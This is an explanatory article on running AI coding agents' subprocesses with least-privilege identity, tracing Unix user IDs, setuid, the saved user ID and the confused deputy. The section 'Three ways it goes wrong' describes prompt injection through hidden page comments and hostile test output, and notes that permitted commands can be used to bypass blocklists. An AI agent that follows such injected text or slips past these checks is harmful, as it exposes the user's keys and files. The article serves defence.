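# Least-privilege identity for subprocesses spawned by autonomous AI agents

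## Processes, user IDs and agents that run commands

Least-privilege identity for an AI agent's subprocesses means that the commands an agent runs act under an identity with only the permissions those commands need. An AI agent here is software in which a language model works through a task by running commands on a computer, such as those that list files, install packages, compile code and run tests. Each command runs as a separate program, and the operating system controls which files and other resources it may use. On Linux, macOS and other Unix-family systems, this access depends mainly on the user account the program runs under. By default, that is the account of the person who started the agent, so a command that only needs to run some tests can also read, change or delete nearly everything that person can.

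Unix programmers faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s, and many of the tools that developers now use to confine agents date from the decades since. These tools all rely on a few basic parts of the operating system.

### The kernel and the user ID

The kernel is the part of an operating system that provides services to all the other programs. *Operating system interfaces*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the small Unix-like system xv6, describes the standard design, in which each running program is a process with its own memory for instructions and data. The processor's protection hardware prevents the process from accessing memory outside its own. To use anything else, such as a file or a network connection, the process has to make a system call, a request that passes control to the kernel until the work is done. Unix controls access at this point. For example, when a process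 makes a system call to open a file, the kernel checks the process's identity before opening it.

That identity is a number called the user ID. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, Ritchie and Thompson's revised version of their 1974 paper, describes an arrangement still in use. The system gives each user a unique user ID and marks every new file with the user ID of its owner. Nine bits on the file record whether the owner, the other members of the owner's group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. In the system the paper describes, a program called init checks the password when someone logs in, sets its process's user ID to that person's, and replaces itself with a shell, the program that reads typed commands and runs them. The kernel treats the shell like any other program.

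Groups let several people share files without opening them to everybody. A Linux process has a main group ID and can belong to up to 65,536 supplementary groups, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*. It also has several user IDs, which are all the same for an ordinary command. Most permission checks use the effective user ID.

The kernel uses only one of the three sets of bits for each request. Under the rules in *path_resolution(7)*, another Linux manual page, the owner's bits apply if the effective user ID of the process equals the file's owner. Otherwise, the group's bits apply if one of the process's groups matches the file's group, and the last set applies to all remaining processes. For example, if a file belongs to user 1000 and the group "staff" and has the permissions `rw-r-----`, a process with user ID 1000 can read and write it, any other process in the staff group can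 read it, and the rest get the error "Permission denied". On a directory, the execute bit grants permission to search, which means to reach the directory's contents, and the kernel checks it for every directory along the path. Closing a home directory to other users therefore also protects files below it whose own permissions are too loose.

User ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator, which bypasses all these checks on a traditional Unix system. Linux divides root's powers into separate units called capabilities, but a process that runs as user 0 ordinarily has the ones that override file permissions. The kernel also checks user IDs when one process tries to send another a signal, for instance to stop it, and when it enforces resource limits.

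### How one program starts another

Unix splits the starting of a program into two system calls, fork and exec. Ritchie and Thompson's shell used them for every command, in a sequence that shells still follow:

1. The parent process calls fork. The kernel creates a near-exact duplicate, the child, which has its own process ID and a separate copy of the parent's memory. Both carry on from the same point in the same code. Fork returns 0 in the child and the child's process ID in the parent, so each can tell which one it is.
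2. The child prepares the ground. It is still running the parent's code, so it can change directory or send its output to a file before the new program starts.
3. The child calls exec with the name of a program file. The kernel throws away the child's code and data and loads the new program in their place. A successful exec never returns, because the code that called it no longer exists.
4. The parent waits for the child to finish and then continues.

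The file in step 3 may also be a script, a text file whose first line begins with `#!` and names an interpreter. The kernel then runs the interpreter and passes it the script's name, as *EXECVE(2)* explains. Many test scripts start this way.

Neither call checks whether the new program should have the parent's authority, and the child keeps most of what the parent had. The table below draws on *credentials(7)*, *fork(2)*, *exec(3p)* and *environ(7)*.

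| What the process has | At fork | At exec |
|---|---|---|
| User and group IDs | The child gets copies | They stay the same, unless the program file carries a special mark that changes the effective ID |
| Environment variables | The child gets a copy | The caller passes on the same list or supplies a new one |
| Open files | The child gets copies of the parent's file descriptors, the numbers that refer to open files | They stay open, except those with a "close-on-exec" flag |
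| Working directory | The child starts in the parent's | It stays the same |
| Memory | The child gets a copy | The new program replaces it |

Two of these rows, environment variables and open files, are easy to overlook. Environment variables are strings of the form `NAME=value` that programs use for settings, and developers often put secrets in them. If someone types `export GITHUB_TOKEN=...` in a terminal, every program then started from that terminal inherits the token and passes it to its own children unless it removes the token first. For open files, the kernel checks permission when a process opens the file, not at each later read, so a descriptor that survives exec keeps working even if the new program could not have opened the file itself.

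The natural point to give a child process less authority than its parent is also between fork and exec. Background services that run as root routinely fork, switch the child to a less powerful user ID, and then call exec. A program started by an ordinary user cannot do this directly, because the kernel does not let an ordinary process switch to another user's ID. This restriction causes much of the difficulty with agents, which people usually run from their own accounts.

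### A model and a harness

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs ordinary software around it, called the harness, to act on a computer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that provides the model's tools and manages the text the model sees.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The definition of one tool, "shell", includes fields for the command to run, the working directory and a time limit, none of which specifies a user account. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its fields. In Bolin's example, the model calls "shell" with the command `cat README.md`, which prints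 a file, and the path of the project directory. The harness runs the command as a subprocess (a process started by another process), adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message instead of a tool call.

The model has no identity on the user's machine. Wiesen, an engineer on the Codex team, explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the Codex model runs in a data centre, while the harness runs on the user's laptop. To the kernel, the agent is therefore just a harness process and its children, which have user IDs like any other processes. Wiesen writes that by default Codex has the permissions of a real user and can do everything the user can. Anthropic similarly says that Claude Code can do anything the user can do from the command line.

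### Alice's test run

Suppose Alice, whose user ID is 1000, opens a terminal on her Linux laptop and starts a coding agent in the directory of one of her projects. She asks it to run the project's tests. The test script comes from a package that she installed but did not write. Several agents now come with a sandbox, which imposes limits on a process and its descendants from outside, but Alice has not set one up.

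The model returns a tool call with the command `npm test`, which tells the JavaScript package manager npm to run the project's tests. The harness forks, and the child process calls exec to start npm. npm starts the test script the same way. Alice's shell got user ID 1000 when she logged in. The harness, npm and the test script each inherited that ID from the process that started them, and anything the script starts will inherit it too.

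If the script asks to open Alice's private SSH key, the file that proves her identity to other computers, the kernel checks that the process may search each directory on the path. It compares the file's owner, 1000, with the effective user ID of the process, also 1000. It looks at the owner's bits, finds read permission and opens the file. Alice's own SSH program goes through the same check with the same result. If nobody changes anything, the script can reach:

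- the SSH keys in `~/.ssh`, with which Alice logs in to servers and uploads code
- the files in her home directory where command-line tools keep credentials for cloud providers and GitHub, and any tokens in the environment of the terminal
- her other projects, including their source code and the `.env` files that often hold passwords and access tokens
- the network, because file permissions have no bearing on outgoing connections and a typical laptop lets any process make them

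The script can also write files, and its changes can do harm long after the tests end. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives several examples. A line added to `~/.zshrc` runs whenever Alice opens a new terminal that uses zsh. A changed address in `~/.gitconfig` can redirect her data to an attacker's server. A doctored copy of Python in `~/.local/bin` can run in place of the real one.

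The script still cannot overwrite system files that belong to root or open another user's private files on the same machine. The permission scheme comes from shared computers, and it still protects their users from one another. It does little for Alice, because most of what a thief would want from her laptop belongs to user 1000.

### Three ways it goes wrong

Harm can be accidental. The model may choose the wrong command, or the test script may contain a clean-up step that deletes the wrong directory. The blog post *Your coding agent has your keys* argues that the useful question about an agent is what it can reach when it is wrong, and a mistaken command run as Alice can reach everything on the list above. Harnesses can help undo some mistakes. Claude Code, for example, saves a copy of each file before the model edits it so that the user can restore it, but Anthropic notes that this cannot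 undo actions on remote systems such as databases.

A second possibility is that the subprocess runs hostile code. Alice asks for the tests, and the model correctly runs `npm test`, but the package's author, or someone who has taken over the package, has added a few lines that read her keys and send them elsewhere. A better-behaved model would not prevent this, because the model does not control what the script does once it is running.

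The third is prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions where the model will read and follow them. The model receives Alice's request and the contents of files, web pages and command output as one body of text, and it cannot reliably tell whose instructions are whose. The injected text may sit in a code repository, a proposed change to the code, or an instruction file written for agents. The same blog post gives the example of a comment in a web page's source, invisible to a human reader, that asks for a "diagnostic" that involves reading the local shell configuration. Security staff at NVIDIA regard this kind of indirect injection as the primary threat to coding agents. Because the harness adds the output of every command to the prompt, hostile code such as a malicious test script could also inject instructions by printing them.

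The harness can check every tool call before it runs and ask Alice to approve it, but NVIDIA's guidance gives two reasons why this is not enough. First, people who approve commands all day stop reading them. Second, once a command such as `npm test` has started, the harness cannot monitor or control which files the script opens or which programs it launches. An attacker can therefore get around a blocklist by having a permitted command run the blocked one.

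The kernel does handle all those later requests, and it decides them largely by user ID. Running the script as Alice is easiest, and it makes agents useful without any setup because her tools and project files work immediately. An account with no connection to Alice could not open her keys, but it might not be able to open the project either, and the tests have to read the source code and usually write something. The choice is therefore whether to run the test script as Alice, as Alice with fewer permissions, or as another user to whom she has given access to the project directory.

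## Running a program with another user's authority, 1973 to 1988

Alice's test script runs with more authority than it needs, but the designers of Unix had to deal early on with users who had too little. The standard example is changing a password. Unix kept the encrypted passwords in `/etc/passwd`, a file with one line for each user. Everyone could read the file, because programs used it to turn user IDs into names. Only root could write to it, because anyone else with write access could have replaced root's password. Alice therefore needed another way to change her own line.

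File permissions cover a whole file, so they cannot limit Alice to changing her own line. Instead of requiring root to make every change by hand, Unix let Alice run a program that had permission to write to the file and changed only her line.

### The set-user-ID bit

The set-user-ID bit marks a program file so that the program runs with the authority of the file's owner, no matter who starts it. Dennis Ritchie invented it at Bell Laboratories, which applied for a patent on 9 July 1973 and received it on 16 January 1979. The *UNIX Programmer's Manual* of November 1971 (Thompson and Ritchie, 1971) already listed the bit among a file's permissions.

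The bit relies on each process having two user IDs: the effective user ID, which the kernel checks, and the real user ID, which identifies the person who started the process. When a process calls exec on a file with the set-user-ID bit, the kernel changes the effective ID to the ID of the file's owner and leaves the real ID alone. The program for changing passwords, `passwd`, belongs to root and has the bit, so Alice's change goes as follows:

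1. Alice types `passwd`. Her shell forks, and the child has 1000 as both its real and its effective ID.
2. The child calls exec. The kernel finds the bit on the file and sets the effective ID to 0. The real ID stays at 1000.
3. The program looks up its real ID to find out who started it. It then asks for the old password and the new one, as the UNIX Programmer’s Manual's *passwd* page describes.
4. The program writes Alice's new line to the password file. The kernel permits this because the effective ID is 0.
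5. The process ends. Alice's shell, a separate process, has had user ID 1000 throughout.

Only the program's code limits the change to Alice's line. The kernel does not check this, so whoever installs a set-user-ID program has to trust its author.

A set-user-ID program does not have to belong to root. Ritchie's patent, *Protection of data file contents* (1979), gives the example of a file that records how much computer time each user has used. The file belongs to an accounting user, and no one else can access it directly. A set-user-ID program owned by the same user compares the caller's real ID with the records and returns only the caller's own. A mistake in that program could expose the accounting files, but it would not give the caller control of the rest of the system.

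Other users must not be able to write to a file that has the set-user-ID bit, or they could copy a shell over it and run that shell with the owner's authority. Under the rules in the 1971 manual, users could give away their files, but not files with the bit. Otherwise, Alice could have set the bit on her own program, given the program to Bob and run it with Bob's authority.

In the patent, the effective ID goes back to the real ID whenever the program starts another program. *On the Security of UNIX* (Ritchie, 1977) describes a different rule in Unix, where the changed effective ID lasts until the process ends or runs another set-user-ID file. Linux also keeps it across exec. A set-user-ID root program that starts an ordinary command therefore passes on root's authority unless something removes it first. Files that the command creates will also belong to root, because new files take the effective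 ID as their owner, as *Access rights for suid programs* (Harris, 1983) explains.

### The early setuid() rule

A program that holds root's authority throughout its run can misuse it by accident. Ritchie's 1977 paper describes an old version of the `mail` command that belonged to root and had the set-user-ID bit, so it could deliver messages to people who had closed their directories to others. The command also read the sender's files as root, so anyone could mail himself another user's private file.

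A worse attack used the mail program to write to the password file. The attacker first made `/tmp/.mail` a link to that file, which gave the file a second name. He then mailed `/tmp/.mail` a line, in the password file's format, that would let him log in as root. The mail program wrote the line to the password file with root's authority.

A safer mail program would have read the sender's file with the sender's authority and then gone back to root's authority to deliver the message. The system call for changing user IDs, setuid(), did not allow this. In 1971 only root could use it. PWB/UNIX's *setuid(II)* (1973), a manual page dated that August, has a slightly looser rule, which the UNIX Programmer’s Manual's *setuid(2)* page repeats in the system's seventh edition. Chen, Wagner and Dean, in *Setuid Demystified*, a 2002 study of these system calls, split it into two cases:

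- If the effective user ID is 0, setuid(x) sets both the real and the effective user ID to x, whatever x is.
- If the effective user ID is not 0, setuid(x) succeeds only when x equals the real user ID, and it sets the effective user ID to x.

The table applies the rule to a set-user-ID root program that Alice has started.

| Event | Result | Real ID | Effective ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice starts the program | The kernel applies the bit | 1000 | 0 |
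| The program calls setuid(1000) | Allowed, because the effective ID is 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| The program calls setuid(0) | Refused, because neither ID is 0 | 1000 | 1000 |

After the first call, the kernel has no record that the process ever had root's authority, so it treats the second call like one from any other process of Alice's. Calling setuid(0) first makes both IDs 0, but the next call to setuid(1000) still changes both to 1000. A process therefore had to either keep root's authority or give it up permanently.

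The program could get round this by forking a child that switched permanently to Alice's ID and read her file, while the parent remained root and delivered the message. System V, AT&T's later version of Unix, solved the problem within one process by adding a third ID, the saved user ID.

The setuid() rule also prevents Alice from using the bit to confine her test script. Suppose an administrator creates an account called "tester" with very little access, and a copy of the test program that is owned by tester and has the set-user-ID bit. When Alice runs the copy, its effective ID becomes tester's, and the kernel refuses to open her SSH key. But the real ID is still 1000, so hostile code in the program can call setuid(1000) and regain her authority. The bit protects the program owner's files from the person who runs the program, but it doesn't protect that person from the program.

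### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. It used the term "principal" for an identity to which a system grants permissions. On Unix, this is in practice a user account.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of least privilege is that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. Saltzer's 1974 wording, which Seamons (2017) reproduces in lecture slides, covered every program but only "privileged" users. The 1975 version also covers ordinary users, who have no special privileges on the machine.

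Four of the other principles bear on subprocesses:

- Fail-safe defaults: the system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. If someone forgets a rule, a legitimate request fails and the user soon notices. When the rules list what to forbid instead, a forgotten rule leaves access open, possibly without anyone noticing.
- Complete mediation: the system should check every access to every object. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request.
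- Separation of privilege: where feasible, access should depend on two separate conditions, as with a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys.
- Least common mechanism: users should share as little machinery as possible, because a fault in a shared part can harm everyone who depends on it.

The set-user-ID bit serves least privilege well for Alice, who can change her password without knowing root's password or having general write access to the password file. The bit also fits fail-safe defaults, since the file stays closed to everyone except through the one program root has marked. The `passwd` program adds a form of separation of privilege by asking for the old password, which stops a passer-by at Alice's unattended terminal from locking her out. This second condition comes from the program's code, since the bit itself requires only permission to run the program.

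The setuid bit does much worse when least privilege is applied to the program. `passwd` has to change one line of one file, but it gets permission to read and write every file on the machine. The accounting program in the patent comes closer to least privilege because its owner has few files.

Set-user-ID root programs also weaken complete mediation. The kernel checks every attempt to open a file, but a process with effective ID 0 passes all these checks. `passwd` itself must check that the line belongs to the caller, and the kernel cannot detect whether the program skips this check. If a set-user-ID program opens the password file for writing, gives up root and then starts another program, the new program can inherit a file descriptor that still allows writing to the file.

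The setuid bit also conflicts with the principle of least common mechanism. All users depended on the same `mail` program, and one fault in it gave any of them root's authority. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) applies two of the same principles, least privilege and complete mediation, to attacks on AI agents.

### Hardy's confused deputy

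*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the account "nearly true", with inessential details changed. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix did.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also changed the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. Ordinary users could not write to that directory, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files licence", which allowed a program to write to files in its own directory, whoever ran it.

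SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing data.

Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output outside the user's directory, but users sometimes have good reason to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and some users might have legitimate access to files there. Checking only for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct until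 someone else granted the licence, and finding out that it had become wrong would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

The compiler had authority from two parties. The user's authority covered the debugging output, and the licence covered the statistics. When the compiler asked to open a file, it could not specify which authority to use. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it acts for one party and can be led to misuse authority it received from another. A coding agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page may be in much the same position.

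Checking the requester's identity does not help here. The system received the same kind of request for STAT and for BILL, from the same process with the same licence, and correctly identified the compiler both times. To refuse the second request, it would have needed to detect that the user had supplied the file name and had no right to the file. But a file name is only a string of characters, with no record of where it came from.

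The licence is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that applies to whatever a process does, without the process choosing to use it for a given request. The effective user ID on Unix works the same way. When root's `mail` program wrote to the password file, it made an ordinary write request, and the kernel applied root's authority automatically.

The accident would differ slightly on Unix, because the set-user-ID bit replaces the effective ID, whereas Tymshare's licence added to the user's authority. A Unix compiler owned by a separate "sysx" account could write to STAT and BILL but not to a user's private directory. A compiler owned by root could write to all of them, and a user could destroy the billing file just as at Tymshare.

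### Capabilities

Hardy proposes replacing file names and permission checks with capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that identifies an object and proves its holder may use it. The ticket is unforgeable because the operating system creates it, and a program cannot make one up as it can a file name. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a software blog, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

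With capabilities, Tymshare's staff would have installed the compiler with a capability for STAT, and each user would have passed it another for the debugging file. The compiler would have used the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user would have needed a capability for BILL to overwrite it, and ordinary users would not have had one. The compiler would not have had to check file names or which user had called it.

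Linux uses the word "capability" differently, to mean one of the separate units into which it divides root's powers. Chen and colleagues call this a misnomer. A Linux capability that overrides file permissions applies to every file the process opens, so it is a form of ambient authority.

A file descriptor on Unix is closer to Hardy's idea. Suppose Alice types `compile prog > debug.txt`, which sends the compiler's output to a file. The shell's child process opens `debug.txt` with Alice's user ID and then calls exec, so the compiler receives an open descriptor instead of a name. If Alice types the path of the billing file instead, the kernel denies the child access to it before the compiler starts, even if the compiler is a set-user-ID program owned by root.

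Hardy reports that his company's capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists and performed very well. The essay contains no measurements, and Hardy was a senior architect at Key Logic, which developed one of these systems, KeyKOS. He also warns that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms ended up with the disadvantages of both.

### Could a careful compiler have prevented it?

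An access list names the principals that may use an object. Unix permission bits are a compact form of one. Defenders of access lists can reply that the compiler was careless, and that a well-written program can check the user's rights, or switch to the user's identity, before opening a file for the user.

Unix provided a call for the first approach, access(), which tests whether the real user ID would be allowed to use a file. The UNIX Programmer's Manual describes it as useful to set-user-ID programs. If the compiler calls access() on the name of the debugging file, the check fails for BILL and the compiler can stop. It must not make the same check on STAT, because the user has no right to that file either and the compiler would be unable to record its statistics. Edwards raised this limitation in *ACCESS(2) sometimes NOT useful*, a 1983 complaint to a Unix discussion group. The programmer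 therefore has to know whose authority should apply to each file the program opens.

The check also leaves a gap between access() and the call that opens the file, during which another process can run. A user can give the name of a harmless file, wait for the check to pass and then replace that file with a link to BILL. The compiler then opens BILL with its own authority.

Switching identity closes this gap, because the kernel checks the user's rights as it opens the file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then try to open BILL with the user's authority, and the system would deny access. But Hardy writes that some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and that the call did not cover the system's permissions for things other than files.

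A set-user-ID compiler on early Unix could have protected BILL with a single, irreversible switch to the user's ID. It would open STAT with the owner's authority, call setuid() with the user's ID, and then open the debugging file. If the user had named BILL as the debugging file, the kernel would refuse to open it, but the descriptor for STAT would still work. This method works because the descriptor behaves like a capability, but it fails if the compiler later needs to open another protected file.

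The defence therefore works for this one compiler. Hardy asks readers to show, as an exercise, that access lists do not solve the problem. That overstates the case, because a program that switches correctly before every access is safe from this attack. His argument is stronger as a point about defaults. If a programmer forgets to switch authority before one access, the program uses whichever authority it already has, and normal use may never reveal the mistake. With capabilities, a program that lacks the right one cannot open the file, so the mistake leads to denied access, as Saltzer and Schroeder wanted.

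The defence also assumes that the program is not malicious. Hardy mentions a companion problem, the Trojan horse, in which a user runs a program and so gives it all of his authority. Alice does this when she runs `npm test`. Hostile code in the test script will not call access() or switch to a weaker identity, so someone else has to limit its authority before it starts. In a capability system, Alice could pass it the project directory but not her SSH keys. On Unix, the limit has to come from a different user ID or from restrictions that the script cannot remove.

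## The saved user ID and the rules for giving up privilege, 1980s to 2014

Before Alice's test script can run under a different user ID, some process has to change its own user ID and then start the script. Early Unix had one system call for this, setuid(), and a process that used it to give up root could not get root back. In the 1980s the two main branches of Unix, AT&T's System V and Berkeley's BSD, fixed this in different ways. The POSIX committee then tried to accommodate both in a common specification for Unix-like systems. Programmers ended up with four overlapping calls, some of which behave differently across systems.

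The differences matter to anyone who starts an untrusted command, because a process can seem to have given up its privileges while still keeping a privileged ID.

### Three user IDs

On a current Unix system, every process has a real, an effective and a saved user ID. The real ID records the process's owner, the effective ID decides most access, and the saved ID is one that the process can make effective again. When Alice runs an ordinary command, its real, effective and saved IDs are (1000, 1000, 1000). When she runs `passwd`, the set-user-ID bit makes them (1000, 0, 0).

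A process can drop privilege temporarily or permanently, and Chen and colleagues define each by where the privileged ID remains. In a temporary drop, the process removes the privileged ID from its effective ID but keeps it in its saved ID. For `passwd`, this would give (1000, 1000, 0), and the program could later make 0 effective again. In a permanent drop, the process removes the privileged ID from all three IDs, which gives (1000, 1000, 1000).

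A temporary drop protects against a program's own mistakes, such as those of the old `mail` command, but not against hostile code, which can make the same call the program uses to regain its privilege. A launcher that is about to run Alice's test script therefore needs a permanent drop.

Linux has a fourth user ID, the filesystem user ID (fsuid), which it uses to check access to files. The fsuid normally equals the effective ID, and only the rarely used setfsuid() call sets it separately. Besides its supplementary groups, a process also has real, effective and saved group IDs, which follow much the same rules as the user IDs.

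### System V, BSD and POSIX

The Berkeley developers kept the two existing IDs and let programs exchange them. Torek (1995) recalled in *Re: UIDs*, a message to a Unix discussion group, that 4.2BSD replaced setuid() with setreuid(), which takes a new real ID and a new effective ID. Root could set any pair, and any other process could set each ID to the current value of either one. A `mail` program that Alice had started, with real ID 1000 and effective ID 0, could swap the two, open her file with her authority, and swap them back to deliver the message.

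Torek found this cumbersome because each such file access takes three system calls. It is also fragile, because if a signal interrupts the program between the two swaps, the signal handler runs with the IDs the wrong way round. A programmer can also easily swap an odd number of times by mistake.

AT&T's developers added the saved user ID instead. The kernel sets this ID when a program starts, and the process can then switch its effective ID between the real ID and the saved one. Torek thought the idea was reasonable but the implementation was terrible, because AT&T reused the name of the old call, setuid, for the new operation. If the effective ID was 0, setuid(x) set all three IDs to x. Otherwise it changed only the effective ID.

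As a result, a set-user-ID program owned by root could not drop its privilege temporarily, although it would have benefited most from doing so. A set-user-ID program owned by an ordinary account could drop its privilege temporarily but not permanently, because the saved user ID still held the account's ID.

The first POSIX standard, in 1988, adopted the same rule. When a programmer asked in 1990 how a root program should switch back and forth, Harris (1990), in *POSIX Saved-Set-IDs v. System V*, replied that the program's author would have to lobby for seteuid(), a separate call that changed only the effective ID. Harris and Torek, who wrote much nearer the time than Chen and colleagues, describe only the overloaded setuid(), whereas Chen and colleagues write as if System V had offered seteuid() along with the saved ID. Casper Dik, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, dates seteuid() to System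 V Release 4 in a reply to Torek.

4.4BSD switched to the saved ID, added seteuid(), and made setuid() set all three IDs for every caller. After that, any program on BSD could permanently drop its privilege by calling setuid(getuid()), where getuid() returns the real ID. On System V, the same call was permanent only if the program's effective ID was 0.

POSIX left the difference unresolved by making the effect of setuid() depend on whether a process had "appropriate privileges", a term each system could define for itself. According to the POSIX rationale, reproduced in Linux man-pages' *setuid(3p)*, a portable program could not find out whether it had these privileges. Later editions of POSIX required every system to support the saved ID and added seteuid().

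None of these calls let a program set the saved ID directly. A later call, setresuid(), does, by taking a value for each of the three IDs. It first appeared in HP-UX, Hewlett-Packard's Unix, according to OpenBSD's manual. Linux and FreeBSD adopted it, but POSIX left it out for decades. Kerrisk (2020) proposed adding it to the standard in *Addition of setresuid()/setresgid()/getresuid()/getresgid()*, arguing that the older calls' odd behaviour invited mistakes with obvious security implications. The Open Group (2024) included it in the next edition. NetBSD still lacked it in November 2024, according to the bug report *unistd.h* (Campbell, 2024).

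The table shows the current rules on Linux, based on the Linux man-pages for *setresuid(2)* (2025), *seteuid(2)* and *setreuid(2)*, and the POSIX text for setuid(). A Linux process is privileged if it has the capability CAP_SETUID, which it ordinarily has while its effective user ID is 0. A privileged process may use any of the four calls with any user ID.

| Call | What an unprivileged process may request | Which IDs change |
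|---|---|---|
| setuid(x) | x must equal its real or saved ID | Only the effective ID, or all three if the process is privileged |
| seteuid(x) | x must equal one of its three IDs | Only the effective ID |
| setreuid(r, e) | r must equal its real or effective ID, and e one of its three IDs | The real and effective IDs, and usually the saved ID |
| setresuid(r, e, s) | Each value must equal one of its three IDs | All three, each to the value given |

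In the last two calls, a value of -1 leaves that ID alone.

The word "usually" in the setreuid() row refers to a rule that Kerrisk calls bizarre. The saved ID takes the new effective value if the caller specifies a real ID, or if it sets the effective ID to something other than the old real ID. The POSIX rationale gives a reason for a rule like this. If a process at (1000, 1001, 1001) swapped its real and effective IDs and kept its saved ID, it would be at (1001, 1000, 1001). An ordinary user may send a signal only to a process whose real or saved ID matches her own, so Alice could no longer stop a process she had started, even though it was acting with her authority.

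### What the 2002 study found

Chen, Wagner and Dean set out to document how the calls that set user IDs behaved in three kernels, Linux 2.4.18, Solaris 8 and FreeBSD 4.4. They first read the source code, but found this slow and error-prone, so they wrote a program to determine the rules by experiment.

The program treats the kernel as a finite-state machine, in which each state is a triple of user IDs and each system call moves the process from one state to another. Linux user IDs have 32 bits, so there are 2^96 possible triples, too many to try. But the kernels only compare a user ID with another ID or with 0, copy it, or set it to 0. One ordinary ID therefore behaves like any other, and (100, 100, 100) is the same case as (200, 200, 200). A model with root and one ordinary user needs only 8 states, and adding a second ordinary user raises that to 27.

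The program runs as root and repeats these steps for every state and every call:

1. It forks a child process.
2. The child uses setresuid() to put itself into the chosen state.
3. The child makes the call under test, reads its three IDs and reports them to the parent.
4. The parent records the transition.

A full run takes a few seconds. The method corrected several mistakes in the researchers' hand-built model and revealed errors in the FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux manuals. It assumes that nothing outside the recorded state affects the outcome. The researchers checked this assumption in the source code and found one exception on Linux, where they also had to record whether the process had the capability to set user IDs.

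Surprisingly, a process cannot always set its effective ID to the value it already has, or swap its real and effective IDs. The table shows what happens to a process with the IDs (100, 200, 100).

| Request | Linux 2.4.18 | Solaris 8 | FreeBSD 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| setuid(200) | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| seteuid(200) | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| setreuid(200, 100) | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

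A call that returns success but does less than the programmer intended is more dangerous than one that is refused with an error. Suppose Alice starts a set-user-ID program owned by root. The program drops its privilege temporarily, does some work, and then tries to drop it permanently.

| Step | Linux and Solaris | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|
| The program starts | (1000, 0, 0) | (1000, 0, 0) |
| It calls seteuid(1000) | (1000, 1000, 0) | (1000, 1000, 0) |
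| It calls setuid(1000) | (1000, 1000, 0) | (1000, 1000, 1000) |

The last call succeeds on all three systems. On Linux and Solaris it changes nothing, because setuid() leaves the saved ID alone when the effective ID is not 0. Hostile code that later takes over the process can call seteuid(0) and become root.

The model also exposed a bug in Linux. Programs written for other systems don't use the fsuid, so the kernel's developers intended it to be 0 only while at least one of the other three IDs was 0. The calls were supposed to reset the fsuid to the effective ID each time, but setresuid() skipped this step when the effective ID did not change. A root process could therefore call setresuid(1000, 1000, -1), which left 0 only in the saved ID, and then setfsuid(0), which that saved ID permitted. A final setresuid(-1, -1, 1000) changed the saved ID to 1000 but left the fsuid at 0. The other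 three IDs were now all Alice's, but the process still opened files as root. The Linux community confirmed the bug, and according to the current manual, setresuid() always sets the fsuid to the effective ID.

### Failed drops in Sendmail and Exim

Both of the study's examples come from Sendmail, a widely used mail server. Version 8.10.1 belonged to root and had the set-user-ID bit so that ordinary users could put messages in the mail queue. Before doing anything risky for a user, it called setuid(getuid()) to drop root permanently. This normally worked, but Linux kernels before version 2.2.16 had a bug that let a user start Sendmail with an effective ID of 0 and without the capability to set user IDs. The kernel then treated the call as unprivileged and changed only the effective ID, so the process's real, effective and saved IDs went from (1000, 0, 0) to (1000, 1000, 0). An attacker who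 could also take over the process, for instance through a memory error, could set the effective ID back to 0.

Sendmail's developers later followed the principle of least privilege and removed root from this part of the program. In version 8.12.0 the mail queue belonged to a group called smmsp, and Sendmail had the set-group-ID bit, which does for groups what the set-user-ID bit does for users. To drop the group, the program called setgid(getgid()), modeled on its earlier call for user IDs. That call changes all three group IDs only for a privileged process, and Sendmail no longer had root, so the smmsp group stayed in the saved group ID, where an attacker could recover it.

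Chen and colleagues advise programmers to use setresuid() wherever it exists and to avoid setuid(). They also recommend checking each call's return value and then reading the IDs back, because setuid() returns the same success code whether it has changed one ID or three. After a permanent drop, a program should try to regain its old privilege and treat success as an error. The researchers implemented these rules in three functions: one to drop privilege temporarily, one to drop it permanently and one to restore it. As a test, they used the functions to replace all fifteen ID-changing calls in OpenSSH 2.5.2, a program for secure remote login. According to slides from OpenBSD, OpenSSH later implemented the study's recommendations.

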